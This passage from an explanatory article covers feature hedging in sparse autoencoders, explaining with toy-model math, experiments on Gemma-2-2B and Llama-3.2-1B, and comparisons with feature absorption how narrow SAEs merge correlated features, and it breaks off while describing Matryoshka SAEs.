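# Feature hedging: how narrow sparse autoencoders merge correlated features

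## What is feature hedging, and how does it differ from feature absorption?

Feature hedging is a systematic error in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the small networks that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into parts that each stand for one concept. It can occur when an SAE has fewer units than the model has concepts. If a concept without its own unit tends to occur together with one that has a unit, training blends both into that unit, because this gives a lower training loss than a unit for one concept alone. David Chanin, Tomáš Dulka and Adrià Garriga-Alonso described and named the effect in 2025.

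### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google often used in SAE experiments, the list has 2,304 numbers, so each activation is a point in a 2,304-dimensional space.

Most work on SAEs assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in this space, called a feature. The activation for the word "short" might then be the sum of a direction for "starts with S", a direction for the word itself and a handful of others. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably deals with far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the directions overlap slightly but do little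 harm to each other as long as only a few features are active at once. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for SAEs on this basis. If few features are active at a time, a method that looks for sparse combinations of directions should recover them despite the overlap.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation *a* into a list *z*, with one number for each hidden unit, or latent. The decoder turns *z* back into an approximation *â* of the original activation:

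z = ReLU(E a + b)

â = D z + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets (biases), and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A latent fires when its entry in *z* is above zero. Each row of E, together with its offset, determines when one latent fires. The matching column of D is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to how strongly it fires. The number of latents is the SAE's width, which is usually several times the dimension of the activation. For example, the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models, include widths of about 16,000 and 65,000.

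Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The reconstruction loss, or MSE, is the squared distance between activation and reconstruction, averaged over the training data. The L1 penalty is the sum of the latents' values, and λ sets its weight. Some designs drop the penalty and instead keep only the *k* strongest latents. Both methods reduce L0, the average number of latents active on an input.

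A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild activations from a few latents, and its loss doesn't measure whether those latents match concepts. Researchers hope that learning the true features also gives the lowest loss. Hedging and absorption are two situations in which a different set of latents gives a lower loss.

### The reading at stake

Researchers commonly interpret a latent by collecting the texts on which it fires most strongly and giving it a label, such as "starts with S". They then rely on the label to describe what the latent represents. This is safe only if the latent is monosemantic, meaning it responds to one concept and nothing else, and if it fires whenever that concept is present.

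Detection and steering both depend on this reading. In detection, a researcher relies on the encoder, taking the latent's firing as a sign that the concept is present. In steering, a researcher adds the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations to push the output toward the concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* that steering with SAEs is widespread and rests on the assumption that interpretable features make for effective control. For detection, the risk is greatest when somebody needs a complete count of cases. Chanin and colleagues give the examples of bias and deceptive behavior, where a latent that covers most instances but misses the rest would offer false assurance.

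Absorption was named before hedging. *A is for Absorption* appeared online on 22 September 2024. Chanin and colleagues presented it that year at a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the full paper followed at the main conference in 2025. Jin (2026) later reported, in *C2R*, a training method that reduces absorption without worsening reconstruction.

The forum post *Feature hedging: another way correlated features break SAEs* first described hedging in early 2025, as work in progress. An update on 4 April added that a strong sparsity penalty can sometimes remove the effect, but never for hierarchical or negatively correlated features. The paper, *Feature Hedging: Correlated Features Break Narrow Sparse Autoencoders*, followed in May 2025, and a revised version appeared in September.

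### Two conditions for hedging

Hedging requires, first, that the SAE be too narrow, so that at least one feature has no latent. It also requires a correlation between that feature and a feature that does have a latent. Given both conditions, the forum post writes the resulting latent as

latent = f_m + α f_s, with 0 < α < 1

where f_m is the main feature, the one the latent appears to track, and f_s is the secondary feature with no latent of its own. If the two features tend to exclude each other, the sign changes and the latent becomes f_m − α f_s.

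Suppose an SAE has a latent for legal text but none for Latin phrases, which are more common in legal text than elsewhere. The "legal" latent then mixes in a small component of the Latin feature. It fires more strongly on contracts that contain a Latin phrase, and whenever it fires it adds a little of the Latin feature to the reconstruction, even for contracts written entirely in English. If recipes are rarer in legal text than elsewhere, the latent also mixes in a small negative component of the cooking feature. This is called hedging, as in hedging a bet, because the mixing adds a small error on many inputs but reduces the squared error on the few where the missing feature appears.

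Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso consider it almost certain that both conditions hold for SAEs trained on language models. The correlation is hard to dispute, because concepts in text depend on one another in many ways. In the forum post's small artificial examples, the latent appeared to mix features to some degree whenever they were not fully independent.

The claim about width is less certain, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, but indirect evidence supports it. As SAEs grow, their latents keep splitting into finer ones, such as "math" into "algebra" and "geometry", which suggests that the smaller SAEs lacked latents for real distinctions. A commenter on a later forum post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, raised the possibility that the number of features is almost unlimited, with each feature rarer than the last. If so, every SAE that anyone can train in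 practice is narrow. The opposite view, that tens of thousands of latents cover everything a language model represents, seems much harder to defend.

### How absorption works

Absorption arises when two features form a hierarchy, in which the child feature can be present only when the parent is. For example, the parent could be "city in the USA" and the child "New York", in an SAE wide enough to have a latent for each.

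1. A sentence mentions New York. Both features are active, so in a faithful SAE both latents fire.
2. The sparsity penalty puts a cost on both. Yet the general latent adds no information here, because New York is always a city in the USA.
3. Training therefore adds the "city in the USA" direction to the decoder of the "New York" latent. That latent can now rebuild the whole activation alone.
4. The encoder of the general latent changes so that it no longer fires on New York. Reconstruction is as good as before, with one active latent where there were two.
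5. The same thing happens with Detroit, if Detroit also has a latent.

The resulting "cities in the USA" latent fires on Chicago and Houston but not on New York or Detroit. Its strongest examples are all American cities, so a researcher who inspects only the examples where it fires will find the label convincing and miss the exceptions.

Absorption lowers the L1 penalty when both features are active. Suppose the two feature directions are orthogonal unit vectors, both features are active with strength 1, and every decoder direction has length 1. The faithful SAE fires two latents at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. The absorbing SAE fires one latent along the sum of the two directions at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so a difference in reconstruction loss can't offset the faithful SAE's higher penalty. *Sparsity is the enemy of feature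 extraction (ft. absorption)* illustrates this with animals. If "elephant" is active, "animal" must be too, so no information is lost when the "animal" latent stays off.

Chanin and colleagues isolated hierarchy as the cause of absorption using an artificial data set of four features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then changed only the relationship between two features, so that one present in 5% of inputs could occur only alongside another present in 25%. Absorption appeared in the latents for those two features but not in the other two latents.

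They also traced a case in a real model. One Gemma Scope SAE has a latent that tracks words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a score of 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms). It does not fire on the word "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent points about a fifth as much along the "starts with S" direction as the main latent does, but it fires about five times as strongly on this word, so it supplies a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent did. After the researchers removed its "starts with S" component, switching it off had no significant effect. This is strong evidence that the "short" latent carried the information about the first letter. The team found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested.

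### The two failures compared

Feature hedging and feature absorption can both result from features that occur together, and both leave latents that look cleaner than they are. According to the forum post, they differ in almost every other way.

| | Feature hedging | Feature absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction loss (MSE) | Sparsity penalty |
| Which features have latents | One does, the correlated one does not | Both do |
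| Effect of width | Worse in narrower SAEs | Worse in wider SAEs |
| Correlation needed | Any, positive or negative | Hierarchy: child implies parent |
| Pattern in the weights | Roughly the same mixture in a latent's encoder and decoder | Encoder and decoder disagree |

The last row matters most for diagnosis. In absorption, the errors are in the parent latent's encoder, which gains an exception, and in the child latent's decoder, which gains the parent's direction. The parent latent's decoder direction and the child latent's encoder stay correct. In a tied SAE, which uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, the encoder and decoder are less free to differ in this way, and *Broken Latents*, a forum post on small artificial models, reports that tied SAEs resist absorption better. Tying does not protect against hedging in the same way, because the encoder and decoder already share the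 same wrong direction.

Experiments also show a difference between hierarchical and other correlations. The May version of the hedging paper tested pairs of features that were correlated or anti-correlated, but not hierarchical. An SAE with a latent for each feature recovered both exactly, and the correlation caused problems only when a latent was missing. A hierarchical pair causes problems whether or not the SAE has a latent for each feature.

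### One pair at two widths

The forum post demonstrates this with one parent feature and one child feature. The parent is active on 25% of inputs, and the child is active on a fifth of those inputs and no others. These are the same frequencies that produced absorption in the four-feature experiment. The data were artificial, but the parent can be thought of as "city in the USA" and the child as "New York".

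With only one latent, the SAE hedges. In both the encoder and the decoder, the latent points mainly along the parent feature (American cities) and about a quarter as much along the child (New York). It fires on every American city, so it never misses the parent, but its direction is wrong because it includes part of the child. The child is absent four out of five times the parent is present, yet the latent still adds some of the New York feature to the reconstruction of a city like Chicago. Steering a model with this direction would also push it toward New York.

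With two latents, the same pair of features produces absorption. The general latent's decoder improves and now contains only the "city in the USA" direction, but its encoder gets worse, so the latent no longer fires on New York. The "New York" latent's decoder contains both features.

Hedging and absorption differ in the sign of the child feature in the general latent's encoder. Under hedging, the encoder is roughly the parent plus a quarter of the child, which gives 1 when the parent is alone and 1.25 when both are present. Under full absorption, it is roughly the parent minus the child, which gives 1 when the parent is alone and 0 when both are present, so the latent switches off.

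Narrowing an SAE can therefore reduce absorption, but it makes hedging worse. If "New York" has no latent, no "New York" latent can absorb the parent feature. Matryoshka SAEs use this idea by requiring a small first group of latents to reconstruct the input without help from the rest. But hedging requires a correlated feature that lacks its own latent, and each latent removed leaves another feature that can leak into the remaining ones.

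An SAE of intermediate width can show both absorption and hedging in the same latent. Its "cities in the USA" latent may fail to fire on New York and Detroit because they have their own latents, while also containing small components of the Tulsa and Omaha features, which have no latents of their own. According to a reply in the discussion under *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, when an SAE cannot match the number of true features, a wider one should still learn cleaner features than a narrower one, but it will also have a lot more absorption.

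## Why does mixing correlated features lower the training loss?

Mixing lowers the loss because squared error penalizes one large miss more than several small ones. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with a single-latent SAE, which is small enough to work through by hand.

### Four experiments with one latent

The toy model has two features, which are perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. An activation is the sum of the features present, so it can be zero, feature 1, feature 2, or both added together. The researchers kept feature 1 present on 25% of inputs, varied how often feature 2 appears with and without it, and trained a single-latent SAE on each version.

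| Relationship | Feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 when feature 1 is absent | What the latent learned | Did a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Feature 1 only | Not needed |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | Feature 1 plus about ¼ of feature 2 | No |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 | Yes |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 | No |

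The L1 penalty helped in only one case because it mainly discourages mixing that makes a latent fire more often. In the positively correlated version, feature 2 appears without feature 1 on 7.5% of inputs. A latent whose encoder contains some of feature 2 can fire weakly on those inputs too, which raises L0 and the penalty. The latent mixed the two features with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but learned feature 1 alone with 0.1. Even in this version, the penalty removes the mixing only if the correlation is weak enough.

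In the hierarchical version, feature 2 never appears without feature 1, so adding some of feature 2 to the encoder does not make the latent fire on any new input. In the anti-correlated version, the encoder contains a negative amount of feature 2. This weakens the latent's response when both features are present, so if anything the mixing lowers the penalty.

SAEs with two latents recovered both features in the positively correlated pair and in the anti-correlated pair. For the positively correlated pair, the researchers used the same L1 coefficient, 0.001, that had produced mixing with one latent, so the added latent prevented the mixing.

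### Hedging in the decoder bias

When the features were independent, the latent matched feature 1, but the decoder bias learned the direction of feature 2 with magnitude 0.2, which equals the probability that feature 2 is present.

The reason is again squared error. Without the bias, the SAE has a squared error of 1 on the 20% of inputs that contain feature 2, so the average loss is 0.20. With a bias of 0.2, its error rises from 0 to 0.2 on the other 80% of inputs but falls from 1 to 0.8 on the 20% with feature 2. The average loss is then 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

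Chanin and colleagues describe the bias as tracking a feature that is always on. Every other feature is then a child of that feature, and the bias includes a positive component of each feature that has no latent. This does less harm than mixing features within a latent, since researchers don't normally interpret the bias as a concept.

### The loss for one parent and one child

The hierarchical case has an exact solution. Suppose the parent appears alone with probability p and together with its child with probability q. The latent is tied and has no bias, so a single direction of length 1 serves as both encoder and decoder. Let θ be the angle between this direction and the parent:

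latent = cos θ · parent + sin θ · child

At θ = 0 the latent is pure, and at 45° it contains equal amounts of both features. The reconstruction is the projection of the activation onto this direction, so the squared error is the activation's squared length minus the square of the projection:

- Parent alone: 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ
- Parent and child: 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 − sin 2θ

Weighting each error by its probability gives the expected loss:

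L(θ) = p sin²θ + q (1 − sin 2θ)

The slope of this function is p sin 2θ − 2q cos 2θ. Setting it to zero gives the best angle:

tan 2θ = 2q / p

The latent is therefore pure only if the child never appears (q = 0). For a small angle θ (in radians), mixing increases the error by about pθ² when the parent is alone and removes about 2qθ when both are present. However rare the child is, the reduction is larger than the increase if the angle is small enough. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove a related result for SAEs that have enough latents but can activate too few of them at once. For these SAEs, a set of pure latents is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction loss, so training moves away from it.

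For p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, one of the settings for which Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss, the best angle is about 16.8°. At that angle, the latent contains about 0.30 times as much of the child as of the parent.

| Input | Probability | Squared error, pure latent | Squared error, mixed latent | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 0.3 | 0 | 0.084 | +0.025 |
| Parent and child | 0.1 | 1 | 0.445 | −0.055 |
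| Neither | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average loss | | 0.100 | 0.070 | −0.030 |

When the parent appears alone, the mixed latent reconstructs 0.92 of the parent and wrongly adds 0.28 of the child. When the parent and child appear together, the latent fires more strongly and reconstructs 1.19 of the parent and 0.36 of the child. Neither reconstruction is exact, but the average loss is 30% lower than with the pure latent.

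The L1 penalty barely affects this comparison. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is 0.040 for the pure latent and 0.041 for the mixed one, and this increase of 0.001 is far smaller than the 0.030 reduction from mixing. In the researchers' plots, adding the penalty did not move the minimum.

The result agrees with the forum post that first described hedging, which gives the optimum as a solution of

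pα² + (2q − p)α − q = 0

Here α must be the parent's weight and 1 − α the child's, before the latent is rescaled to length 1. Then tan θ = (1 − α)/α, and substituting this into tan 2θ = 2q/p gives the same quadratic. For p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, α is about 0.768, so tan θ is 0.232/0.768, which is again about 0.30.

The amount of mixing depends on how often the child accompanies the parent:

| p (parent alone) | q (both) | Child's share relative to parent's | Loss, pure latent | Loss, best latent |
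|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.0096 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.300 | 0.046 |

The row with p = 0.20 and q = 0.05 has the same frequencies as the hierarchical experiment. The formula gives a share of 0.24, close to the trained SAE's share of about ¼, even though that SAE had biases and separate encoder and decoder weights. A rare child has a small share, roughly q/p. When the child usually accompanies the parent, the latent is close to an even mixture of the two.

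The best direction is also the data's leading principal component, the line that best fits all the points (and passes through zero here, since there is no bias). Principal component analysis is a standard statistical method, and *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) describes its classical connection with autoencoders. Because the line is fitted to all the points, it need not coincide with any one feature.

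### Why the mixing takes the sign of the correlation

The calculation above covers only a parent and its child. A simpler argument, derived here rather than taken from the hedging paper, gives the sign for any pair of features.

Suppose the latent fires at strength 1 exactly when feature 1 is present. Along the direction of feature 2, the SAE can then output only two values: the bias when the latent is off, and the bias plus the decoder's component when it is on. The true value is 1 if feature 2 is present and 0 if not. The constant guess with the lowest squared error is the average, so the best outputs are

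bias = P(feature 2 | not feature 1)

bias + decoder component = P(feature 2 | feature 1)

Subtracting one from the other gives

decoder component = P(feature 2 | feature 1) − P(feature 2 | not feature 1)

In the four experiments, this is 0 for the independent pair, +0.2 for the hierarchical pair, +0.1 for the positively correlated pair and −0.1 for the anti-correlated pair. The signs match what the trained latents learned. In the independent case, the formula also gives the bias of 0.2 that appeared in training.

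The formula underestimates the mixing because it assumes that only the decoder mixes features. In the hierarchical case, it gives the child feature a share of 0.20 in the decoder. If the encoder has the same share, the latent fires more strongly when the child is present, and the best share for the decoder rises to 0.23. Repeating the adjustment leads to 0.24, the exact solution for a tied latent without a bias.

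The formula explains the direction of the mixing, but it also doesn't fully account for the effect of the L1 penalty. For the positively correlated pair, it predicts that 0.1 of feature 2 remains in the decoder even when the encoder is pure, but Chanin and colleagues report that the latent was correct under a strong L1 penalty.

The bias is also why correlation matters, not just how often two features occur together. Independent features still occur together sometimes, but a bias can supply the average amount of the missing feature. Without a bias, the latent has to supply that average itself. In their proof for SAEs without biases, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that features only need to occur together for mixing to lower the loss, whether or not they are correlated.

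### What the toy model assumes

In real models, related features may not be orthogonal. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence, from a fairly small set of features paired with human ratings, that models align related features to encode the relations between them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that networks can arrange correlated features so that their overlap helps reconstruction.

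When the parent and child features overlap, turning a pure latent toward the child still lowers the loss at first, for any cosine similarity strictly between −1 and 1. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that mixing followed the sign of the correlation when they let the features overlap slightly. Overlap does make hedging harder to recognize, because a correct latent for one feature already points partly along the other. The researchers had to subtract the features' own overlap before they could display the mixing, and nobody knows how much to subtract in a language model.

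The worked example uses fixed feature strengths, but real features vary in strength, which affects how much they mix. If the child in the example were twice as strong as the parent, with the same p and q, the best latent would contain equal amounts of both. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a more realistic artificial data set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Strengths vary, features overlap, and a child's strength rises with its parent's. None of the SAE designs tested on it performed perfectly. Those SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so hedging probably contributed, but the data set combines several difficulties and the scores don't separate their effects.

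The toy model adds up features that each occupy one direction. Some concepts, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, may need several dimensions. The derivation does not cover these, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also study only single-direction features.

The solution with the lowest loss describes a trained SAE only if training reaches it. Training came close with one latent and two features, but it may not at larger scale. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 3,500 SAEs on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, varying how many of the features formed parent-child pairs. No SAE recovered all the features, and no latent met the study's definition of two merged features. In the 200 runs that followed the planned protocol exactly, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but most latents pointed far from any true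 feature, and the SAEs fired 10 to 28 times as densely as the features did.

This is a good reason not to assume that a two-feature solution carries over to thousands of features, but it is weak evidence against hedging because the study was designed to find stronger mixing. Its definition of a merger excluded any latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to one of the two features. The mixed latent in the worked example has a cosine similarity of 0.957 to the parent, so it would not count as a merger. It would even pass the study's 0.95 threshold for a correctly recovered feature, although its child component is 0.30 times as large as its parent component.

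## How much hedging is there in SAEs trained on language models?

In a toy model, researchers can see hedging by comparing each latent with the true features. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues had to look for indirect evidence in how an SAE changes when it gains latents. They found signs of hedging at every width they tested, and much stronger signs in narrow SAEs. But their measure can't show how much of a given latent is contamination.

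### Detecting hedging by adding latents

If a latent contains part of a feature that has no latent, giving that feature its own latent removes the reason for the mixing, and the old latent should lose that part. Hedging should therefore make old latents shift along the directions of new ones. Without hedging, the researchers argue, the old latents should stay as they were. Their test has four steps:

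1. Train an SAE on 250 million tokens.
2. Make a copy and add 64 latents with random starting directions.
3. Train both versions on the same further 250 million tokens.
4. Compare the decoder directions of the original latents in the two versions.

The version without new latents serves as a control, because decoder directions drift somewhat during any extra training.

Hedging affects both the encoder and the decoder, so the shift could be measured in either. Chanin and colleagues chose the decoder because absorption changes a parent latent's encoder but not its decoder. A shift in the old decoder is therefore evidence of hedging rather than absorption.

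The researchers summarize the shifts in a score called hedging degree:

h = average over old latents of ( ‖P_new δ‖ − ‖P_rand δ‖ )

Here δ is the difference between a latent's decoder direction in the extended SAE and in the control, with both directions scaled to length 1. P_new projects δ onto the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions, and P_rand projects it onto the space spanned by 64 random ones. The random term is needed because even a meaningless shift lies partly along any 64 directions, with about a sixth of its length captured by 64 random ones in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B (√(64/2,304)). A score above zero means the old latents moved along the new directions more than along random ones.

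For a sense of scale, the best single latent in the earlier parent and child example contained 0.957 of the parent and 0.290 of the child. If the child gets its own latent and the old latent comes to contain only the parent, the old latent moves by 0.290 along the child's direction. Absorption doesn't cause this shift, but it can change the score. When the parent and child each have a latent, absorption usually occurs and turns the new latent's decoder halfway toward the parent. The projection onto the new latent is then only about 0.17, although the same amount of hedging has disappeared.

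### Results for width, layer, L0 and SAE type

Chanin and colleagues ran the test on Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, mostly at a layer near the middle of each. They compared L1-penalty SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep a fixed average number of latents active per input across a batch.

| What varied | Range | Effect on hedging degree |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 128 to 65,536 latents | Much higher in narrow SAEs, especially at 4,096 latents and below; still above zero at 65,536 |
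| L0 | About 5 to 200 | Higher in BatchTopK SAEs at very low L0, but a minor effect compared with width |
| Layer | Early to late | No large effect; the two SAE types have similar scores near the end of the model |
| SAE type | L1 or BatchTopK | Higher in BatchTopK SAEs |

The researchers suggest that L1 SAEs score lower because the penalty discourages mixing between positively correlated features, as it did in the toy model. But in the standard settings, the BatchTopK SAEs had an L0 of 25, against about 50 for the L1 SAEs, and a learning rate about four times as high. Hedging degree depends on how far the decoders move, and a higher learning rate could make them move further whether or not hedging causes the movement. The difference in scores between the two types is therefore weak evidence about hedging.

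In an earlier experiment, the same researchers reported the shift as a share, which is easier to interpret. They started with an SAE of 64 latents on Gemma-2-2B and added 64 at a time until it had 512, training each size on the same 600 million tokens in total. About 40–50% of the change in the old latents lay in the space spanned by the new ones, compared with about 2% for 64 random directions. The share fell as the SAE grew.

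They also trained an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents, then added one more and continued training. The new latent came to fire on references to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that often links a page to a CSS file. Since "rel" can also link to other kinds of files, the researchers think the two features probably form a hierarchy, with "rel" as the parent and CSS as the child.

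One would expect hedging in a pair like this, and nobody chose the pair in advance. But its shift is the most extreme of 8,192, and the researchers inferred the hierarchy from the texts on which the two latents fire most strongly. Counting how often both fire on the same token would be a better test of the relationship.

### How far to trust hedging degree

The researchers added 64 latents at every width, which enlarges an SAE of 128 latents by half but an SAE of 65,536 by only 0.1%. Hedging degree is an average over all the old latents, and most latents in a wide SAE may have no connection to the 64 features that gain a latent. The score could therefore fall with width even if every latent stayed equally contaminated, so hedging may decline less steeply than the score does.

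The direction of the trend is better supported. It also appeared in the growing SAE, where the measure was a share of the change, which isn't diluted in the same way by having more latents. The toy models predict it too.

A latent with a low score may still hedge, because the score covers only the features that the added latents take over. It could contain small amounts of thousands of other missing features and still score close to zero. The score also depends on how many latents the researchers add. For a BatchTopK SAE with 8,192 latents, it rose until they had added about 250. It can't keep rising, because 2,304 independent directions would span the whole space. The new and random directions would then both capture every shift completely, and the score would be zero however much hedging there was.

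The random baseline may also be too easy to beat. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and training pulls both old and new latents toward those directions. Old latents could therefore shift along new ones more than along random ones even without hedging.

In the growing SAE, the 2% baseline is close to 64/2,304, or 2.8%, which suggests that the shares refer to squared length. If so, for 64 unrelated directions to capture 40–50% of the change, the changes and the new latents would have to lie within the same 130 to 160 dimensions, roughly. Such strong concentration is conceivable for SAEs with at most 512 latents, which have to mainly represent the directions where activations vary most. A stricter baseline would draw its random directions from the same distribution as the activations.

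The decoders could also move for other reasons. When "geometry" gains its own latent, an old "math" latent may narrow to algebra and shift away from geometry. Whether this counts as removing contamination depends on whether the model has a general "math" feature, which nobody knows. In a BatchTopK SAE, new latents also compete with old ones for a fixed number of activations, so the old latents learn from different inputs.

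These objections make the size of the effect uncertain, but hedging itself is still plausible because the toy model gives a clear reason for it and the shifts go in the expected direction. The tests only go up to 65,536 latents and models of about two billion parameters, so it is also unknown how much hedging remains in much larger SAEs.

### Looking for hedging without retraining

Measuring hedging degree takes a lot of compute because it requires training two versions of an SAE. A measure that researchers could calculate from a single trained SAE would be more useful.

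The decoder bias seemed a natural measure of hedging. In the toy models it picked up part of every feature without a latent, so it should shrink as more features gain latents. When the researchers extended their growing SAE to about 131,000 latents, the bias shrank at first but began growing again at a width of about 2,000 to 4,000, close to the activation's 2,304 dimensions. Their best guess was that the many small changes from added latents start to add up like random vectors, whose sum grows with the square root of their number.

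In the Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the bias generally shrinks as width increases from about 16,000 to one million latents, even over widths where the bias in the researchers' own SAE grew. It is also much smaller in SAEs with a low L0, and the largest bias is nearly twice the smallest. The researchers had no good explanation for the link with L0. Until someone explains these patterns, the size of the bias is not a reliable measure of hedging.

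Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, used a different measure as a side check in a study of absorption. They took 50 families of related words, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear", and found the latent that most often fired most strongly for each family. The SAE had 32,768 latents and came from layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small open research model. For each latent, they calculated

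hedge score = 1 − |cosine similarity between encoder and decoder|

*Feature hedging* reports a median cosine similarity of 0.94 and concludes that these latents are clean. It also reports a median hedge score of 0.014, but the two medians can't both be right. All the cosines were positive, so a median cosine of 0.94 implies a median hedge score of 0.06.

The larger problem is that the score measures a mismatch between encoder and decoder, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that hedging instead puts roughly the same mixture of features into both. The tied latent in the earlier worked example has a hedge score of exactly 0, even though it mixes features.

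The score responds more to absorption than to hedging. If the encoder is the parent minus the child and the decoder is the parent alone, their cosine similarity is about 0.71 and the hedge score is 0.29. The close match between encoder and decoder in Pythia-160M is therefore some evidence against strong absorption in those latents, but almost no evidence about hedging.

### Does hedging explain why SAEs trail supervised methods?

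Two studies from early 2025 found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods that learn from labeled examples. Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging and absorption are two of the main reasons. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. One test would be to add latents to an SAE and check whether the original latents that shift most also improve most at detection and steering.

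*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. The concepts came from automatic labels for Gemma Scope latents. Detection was measured by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it (0.5 is chance). For steering, a language model rated the output from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
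|---|---|---|
| SAE latent with the matching automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations.

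Choosing a different latent from the same SAE closed about 90% of the detection gap between the automatically labeled latents and difference in means. So most of the gap seems to come from poor labels or a poor choice of latent, as Wu and colleagues partly suspected. Hedging could still contribute indirectly, since a latent that mixes features is harder to label accurately.

The steering results look more favorable to the hedging explanation, because better selection didn't help and a contaminated direction would push the model toward unwanted concepts. But the linear probe steered even worse than the SAE, although it detected concepts very well, so a direction can steer poorly without any hedging.

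Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained classifiers on groups of SAE latents and compared them with ordinary classifiers on 113 data sets. When they used validation results to choose a method for each data set, including the SAE classifiers among the choices slightly reduced average performance under standard conditions. They found that SAE width was "relatively unimportant", while a higher L0 helped.

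Wider SAEs did not do better, as they should have if hedging were the main problem. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because wider SAEs also have more absorption, which could cancel the benefit of less hedging. The main comparisons also used SAEs with about 16,000 latents or more, well above the widths where hedging degree was highest.

Kantamneni and colleagues also traced one failure to a latent that was too specific, which is a different problem from mixing in a correlated feature. The latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

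The closest thing to a test comes from artificial data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that stronger correlations improved reconstruction but slightly reduced detection, as expected from hedging. The best SAE reached an F1 score of about 0.88, against 0.974 for supervised probes. The small effect of correlation doesn't limit how much of this gap hedging could explain, because the data also contained hierarchies, which cause hedging too.

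Later work on steering suggests that the 2025 results understated what SAEs can do. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labeled Gemma Scope latents by matching them to the tags users give posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept the best 50 matches from each site. On several sites, steering with these latents came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights, but prompting still did better.

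These were ordinary SAEs with no correction for hedging, so hedging doesn't prevent all latents from steering well. But the comparison favors the SAEs, because it includes only concepts for which Jørgensen and Hansen found a good match, while AxBench sampled its concepts at random. The latents they selected also steered better than randomly chosen ones when both kept their original automatic labels, so better labels can't be the whole explanation. The selection may also have favored latents with less hedging.

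## What reduces hedging, and at what cost?

Researchers have found several ways to reduce hedging. Each has a drawback or a limit, and none has clearly eliminated it from an SAE trained on a language model.

### Adding latents

The most direct way to reduce hedging is to widen the SAE. As the toy models showed, this removes hedging between features that are merely correlated, but between parent and child features it replaces hedging with absorption.

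A wider SAE also takes more memory and compute. Each latent of an SAE on Gemma-2-2B needs 2,304 encoder weights and as many decoder weights. The widest SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested had 65,536 latents, or about 300 million weights, and still showed some hedging. An SAE with a million latents would have more than 4.5 billion weights, more than the language model itself.

### Matryoshka SAEs

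Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, arrange their latents in nested groups. The smallest group might be the first 128 latents, the next the first 512, and the largest all of them. The training loss adds up a separate loss for each group:

loss = Σₘ ( ‖a − âₘ‖² + λ Sₘ )

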